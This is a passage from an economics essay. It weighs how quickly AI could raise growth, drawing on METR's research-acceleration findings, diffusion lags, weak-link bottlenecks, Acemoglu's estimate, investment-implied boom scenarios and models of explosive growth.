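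This trend comes from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies improve their models partly by having them practice on problems that a computer can mark, which is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Managers face many problems of this kind, such as deciding which products to drop.

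METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and it tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

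Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The evidence is strong that AI will soon be able to do long, well-defined computer tasks, but much weaker that it will soon be able to do the rest of the economy's work. A single date for AI capability therefore leaves out how much the timing differs between jobs.

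### AI that does the installing

Some AI researchers think advanced AI could do much of the work of fitting itself into companies. According to Sarma and colleagues, these researchers expect it to adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its deployment. Competition between companies and between countries would add pressure to adopt it.

New companies provide some early support. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that among startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, those built around AI from the beginning have 25 percent smaller workforces, with fewer managers and entry-level staff. Factories built in the 1920s likewise had layouts designed for electric power from the start. But startups employ a tiny share of workers, and their small teams don't show that a bank with 50,000 employees could make the same change quickly.

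The objection is that much of the lag does not consist of work that AI can do. Managers still have to make decisions and answer for mistakes, companies need regulators' approval, and unions or voters may resist. Companies also have to learn where the technology fails. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group that Sarma and colleagues describe, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On other tasks, they did substantially worse than without it. Newer models can do far more, but each company still has to find out where they fail. Windfall Trust also reports Anthropic's finding that success with its coding tool, Claude Code, depends more on knowing the subject than on knowing how to program, so companies need people who understand the business.

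Suppose a 15-year lag consists of 5 years spent connecting software and cleaning up data, and 10 years spent making decisions, retraining workers and replacing old equipment. If AI cut the time for software and data work by 80 percent and changed nothing else, the lag would still be 11 years. To shorten it to two or three years, AI would also have to speed up decisions that people may not want to delegate.

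### An AI sector that outgrows the rest

The AI industry could also raise national growth by becoming large, even if other industries barely changed. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year adds about 1 percentage point to growth in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the industries that made information technology added 0.7 points a year to American productivity growth in 1995–2004, though they were a small part of the economy.

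In a February 2026 interview, Amodei said that industry-wide spending on AI infrastructure could reach multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. Companies could earn that back only if customers started paying for AI on the same scale within a few years, so plans to spend this much are in effect a bet on a short lag.

Wachter and Wachter estimated the value of Amodei's "country of geniuses" by treating it as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, the average for a cognitive worker. That comes to about $52 trillion a year, well above the output of the United States. The calculation assumes that employers could put all 300 million to work with no lag and that they would produce as much as today's average cognitive worker, although each additional worker would probably add less than the last.

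The main objection is that most of the AI industry's customers are ordinary companies, and if they take ten years to reorganize, they will spend less on AI during that time. Windfall Trust points out that the level of AI investment implies a bet on rapid diffusion, but diffusion is unlikely to be rapid if AI is much better at some tasks, such as coding, than at others. It suggests that companies may be investing so much anyway because they expect AI to improve itself, or that there may be a bubble.

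The AI industry could avoid this limit in a few areas. AI companies use their own models to do research, and a company that discovered a drug with AI could sell it to patients who never used AI. Such products would still need clinical trials and factories, but they wouldn't require thousands of other firms to change how they work.

### AI that speeds up research

If AI can do AI research, each advance could help produce the next. Tom Davidson, who has modeled this process for several years, breaks it into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026). More capable AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

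Progress speeds up without additional chips only if each doubling of AI's capability leads to more than one further doubling. Suppose that doubling capability gives two doublings of research labor. Researchers also need computers to run experiments, so each doubling of labor might give only half a doubling of total research effort. If each doubling of effort then gives 1.2 doublings of capability, the original doubling leads to 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2 more, and progress accelerates. If a shortage of computers cut the 0.5 to 0.3, the product would be 0.72, and progress would slow down unless companies kept buying chips.

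Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace without running short of computers, which is evidence against the immediate bottleneck that some economists expected. A shortage could still appear later, and some improvements may work only in larger models, which need more computers to train. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

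In a different objection, summarized by Windfall Trust, the economist Philip Trammell argues that geniuses in a data center can't simply divide the work among themselves. A thousand copies of a researcher can test a thousand independent ideas at once, but if each idea depends on the result of the last, most of the copies have to wait.

Faster AI research also brings the capability forward without necessarily shortening the lag between capability and economic impact. Suppose the capability is six years away and the lag is fourteen years, so the impact is twenty years away. Doubling the speed of research brings the capability forward by three years, which leaves the impact seventeen years away. A larger saving requires AI to shorten the lag as well, for example by inventing cheap robots that fit into existing factories.

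### The tasks AI cannot do

If a business must complete several tasks to make its product, speeding up some of them leaves it waiting for the others. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links and argue that they could prevent explosive growth.

The limit is easiest to calculate when a business needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. Take a company that spends $100 to make one unit, with $50 going to tasks that AI then does for free. The company can move the $50 it saves to the remaining tasks, which lets it make two units for the same $100. It can't make a third, because each unit still needs $50 of work that AI can't do. In general, if AI makes a share s of costs free, output rises to at most:

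1 ÷ (1 − s) times its earlier level

The table shows this limit and the extra growth it implies if the change takes 10 or 30 years. The last column slightly relaxes the assumption of fixed proportions, so that when some tasks halve in price relative to the others, a company uses about 41 percent more of them (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5).

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output rises to at most | Extra growth a year over 10 years | Extra growth a year over 30 years | Limit with some substitution |
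|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% | 2.3% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% | 8.0% | 100 times |

METR's Thomas Kwa used this kind of limit to analyze how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. If a team used to spend half its time on work other than writing code, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding would at most double the team's output.

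Large effects are possible even under the bottleneck view. Wachter and Wachter estimate that British output per person rose 1.7-fold between 1760 and 1840. Under fixed proportions, AI would have to eliminate about 41 percent of costs to match that, which is demanding but far short of automating everything. Whether it would feel like an industrial revolution depends on how long the rise takes, since a 1.7-fold increase means growth of about 5.4 percent a year over 10 years but only 0.7 percent a year over 80.

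The calculations also depend heavily on how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Making half of all costs disappear would at most double output if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, and at most quadruple it if the proportions could vary a little. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or more, there is no upper limit. Nobody has measured this elasticity for an economy in which AI does half the work, and it would probably rise over time as companies redesigned their products to need less of the scarce tasks.

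The weak links may not last, either. Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, economists at MIT, model an economy in which people produce data whenever they do a task, according to Windfall Trust. As other work gets cheaper, companies spend more on the bottleneck tasks, which then produce more data, and AI eventually learns to do them from that data. In the model, bottlenecks therefore protect wages only for a while. The argument depends on whether companies can record the work in a usable form. Windfall Trust notes that startups now earn money by selling high-quality training data, which suggests that ordinary work doesn't always produce what the models need.

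### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, made the best-known low forecast in 2024. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the costs it saves there:

- AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their value.
- Companies would find it worth using AI in about 23 percent of those within ten years.
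- AI would cut labor costs in those tasks by about 27 percent.
- Labor makes up about 57 percent of costs.

Multiplying these gives about 0.7 percent (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57), or about 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years.

Acemoglu's forecast is now out of date. He based its cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, which could not carry out long tasks alone. The forecast implies that AI would save about 1.2 percent of labor costs by the mid-2030s, but by the second quarter of 2026 American workers already thought it was saving 2.2 percent of their hours. They may be overestimating the savings, as programmers have done before, and they may not turn all the saved time into output.

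His method can also be run with larger inputs. If AI affected half of all tasks, companies used it in half of those, and it cut labor costs there by half, total factor productivity would rise by about 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. That is ten times his estimate. Labor productivity would rise somewhat faster because companies would also buy more equipment, so the result would look like an ordinary productivity surge. The method would produce transformative growth only with much larger shares or a much shorter adoption period. It leaves out new products and faster research, which many people expect to matter most.

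### Inferring a boom from investment

Wachter and Wachter work backward, in several steps, from what the largest technology companies spend to the productivity boom that would justify it:

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their capital wears out each year and the investment just replaced it, they owned about $620 billion.
2. Their actual and projected spending for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion. Some of it replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest expands the stock to about 2.7 times its earlier size.
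3. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much capital only if the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter therefore take 2.7 as the size of the boom that managers expect.

In a rough version of their model, investors want a return of 15 percent a year and the equipment loses 25 percent of its value annually, so each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year. Capital receives a third of the sector's income, so each dollar of capital has to produce $1.20 of output. The companies add about $1.05 trillion of capital, which requires about $1.26 trillion of extra output a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. This essentially treats the output needed to break even as a forecast.

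Wachter and Wachter call this their moderate scenario. For their other scenarios, they assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance in the model | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

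Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives an average of about 26 extra points, but only about 5 of those follow from the investment data. The rest comes from two probabilities that Wachter and Wachter set at 50 percent because that expresses the greatest possible uncertainty. Windfall Trust also considers the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions.

Even the 5 points depend on managers being right. If they are too optimistic, the same money gets spent and the extra output never appears. Wachter and Wachter cite the fiber-optic buildout of the late 1990s as a precedent. In the slides for their study, they call the implied boom an upper bound if managers are overoptimistic, and say that if the boom never comes, the AI buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

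The companies could also overinvest without misjudging AI. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build too much. Applying the calculation to one company at a time gives an implied boom of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, although both sell computing to the same kinds of customers. Companies could also underinvest, since one that wants to keep prices high builds less than its expectations would justify, and a cautious manager may do the same.

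Wachter and Wachter respond to the worry about overbuilding by pointing to American railroads. The network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned about 63 percent of it. By then output per person had nearly tripled, and Wachter and Wachter blame the network's decline on cars and highways, not on a mistake by the original investors. But the track lasted long enough for demand to catch up, whereas the chips in their model lose a quarter of their value every year.

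Their model also has almost no lag. They assume that the AI sector's output was about $870 billion a year before the boom and will reach about $2.3 trillion by the end of 2027. The starting figure is so high because they count all of the five companies' 2022 investment as AI investment, including Amazon's spending on warehouses. Even so, the forecast is easy to test, because these companies and their AI customers would have to earn well over a trillion dollars a year more by 2028 than in 2022.

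### Explosive growth

Some researchers think AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Davidson examined this idea in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would double output in less than three years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments in 2023.

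Their reasoning starts from a feedback loop that held for most of history, in which more people produced more ideas and more food, and more food allowed the population to grow. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer created extra workers. If AI could replace people in nearly all tasks, companies could turn output into workers again by building chips and robots, and the larger workforce would produce more output and more ideas.

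The growth rate of such an economy would be roughly:

share of output invested × output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose that each year in a fully automated economy, each dollar of machines produces $1.20 of output and a quarter of the machines wear out. If the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, it grows by 0.25 × 1.20 − 0.25, or 5 percent a year. If it reinvests half, it grows by 35 percent. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth, which also depends on how cheap the machines are and how much people choose to consume. New ideas would raise each machine's output over time, which could keep growth accelerating.

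Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks in production, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence was not justified. The weak-link argument suggests that replacing most labor would not be enough to sustain such growth. If AI can do 90 percent of the work and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, output can still rise tenfold, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 10 percent.

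Sarma and colleagues report that in Davidson's 2023 model, under many assumptions, only a few years pass between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can replace human researchers entirely. They caution that nobody has systematically replicated the model, and that its results depend mostly on uncertain guesses about how much research AI can automate. Researchers who expect such feedback disagree mainly about how sudden the takeoff would be. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined a *slow takeoff* as one in which world output doubles over four years (about 19 percent growth a year) before it first doubles in one year.

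These models estimate what happens once AI can do almost everything, so they don't predict when that will be. They also include little of the delays seen in past booms. If AI does become that capable, those delays may not apply, because an AI workforce could build new factories and companies instead of waiting for the old ones to change. Past booms are little help in judging this, since no earlier technology could run a company by itself.

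### What economists and forecasters expect

Experts also give different dates for when AI will be capable of all work and when it will do all work. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all jobs. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of such questions can move the answers by many years, so the 69-year gap isn't a reliable estimate of the lag between capability and use.

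Metaculus forecasts depend just as much on the question. Sarma and colleagues report a median forecast for human-level AI of about 2033 as of early 2026, while Wachter and Wachter report about 2028 as of March 2026. They probably used questions that define human-level AI differently.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025 expected AI to have large effects by 2040. The median expert thought it would be comparable to a "technology of the century". Electricity would fit that description, so the typical expert seems to expect a major general purpose technology rather than a second industrial revolution.

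The same panel also disagreed about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. AI solved one in 2026, which suggests that many experts were too cautious about capability. No comparable event has yet shown whether they were also too cautious about the lag.

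Prominent economists split almost evenly into three groups on whether AI was already reducing employment in a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey described by Windfall Trust. Jason Furman called the overall effect "small to zero". David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, expected effects within five to ten years. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute pointed out that real wages stagnated for decades during the industrial revolution.

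### Compared with past surges

The table compares the forecasts with the usual gain from a general purpose technology. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity and the Wachter figures are for GDP, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

| Forecast or case | Extra growth a year, percentage points | Extra output after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 | 0.5% |
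| Wachter and Wachter, moderate | 0.8 | 5% |
| Past general purpose technologies | 1 to 1.5 | 7 to 11% |
| Wachter and Wachter, transformative | 2.8 | 20% |
| Wachter and Wachter, singularity | 8.3 | 58% |
| Explosive growth of 30 percent a year | About 28 | More than five times as much output |

The moderate scenario is slightly smaller than a normal surge. The record AI investment projected through 2027 would therefore make sense even if AI added no more to growth than computers did, provided the gains came quickly. The investment is unusual mainly because it requires those gains by about 2030. In the table of lags, they arrive that early only with the earliest capability date and the shortest lag.

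The larger forecasts have few precedents. South Korea's output per person rose 13-fold between 1960 and 1990 in Wachter and Wachter's figures, or about 9 percent a year, so a whole economy can grow that fast for decades. But South Korea was adopting machines and methods that richer countries had spent a century or more developing. AI might make similar catch-up growth possible for countries at the technological frontier if it produced new methods faster than companies could adopt them. The speed of adoption would then set the growth rate.

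The economy's ability to adjust is another limit. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson writes that economies easily absorbed the employment effects of past surges. He thinks extra growth of 5 to 10 percentage points a year for a few years might be too fast for workers and companies to move where they are needed. If so, unemployment and political opposition could slow the spread of AI just as it began to have transformative effects.
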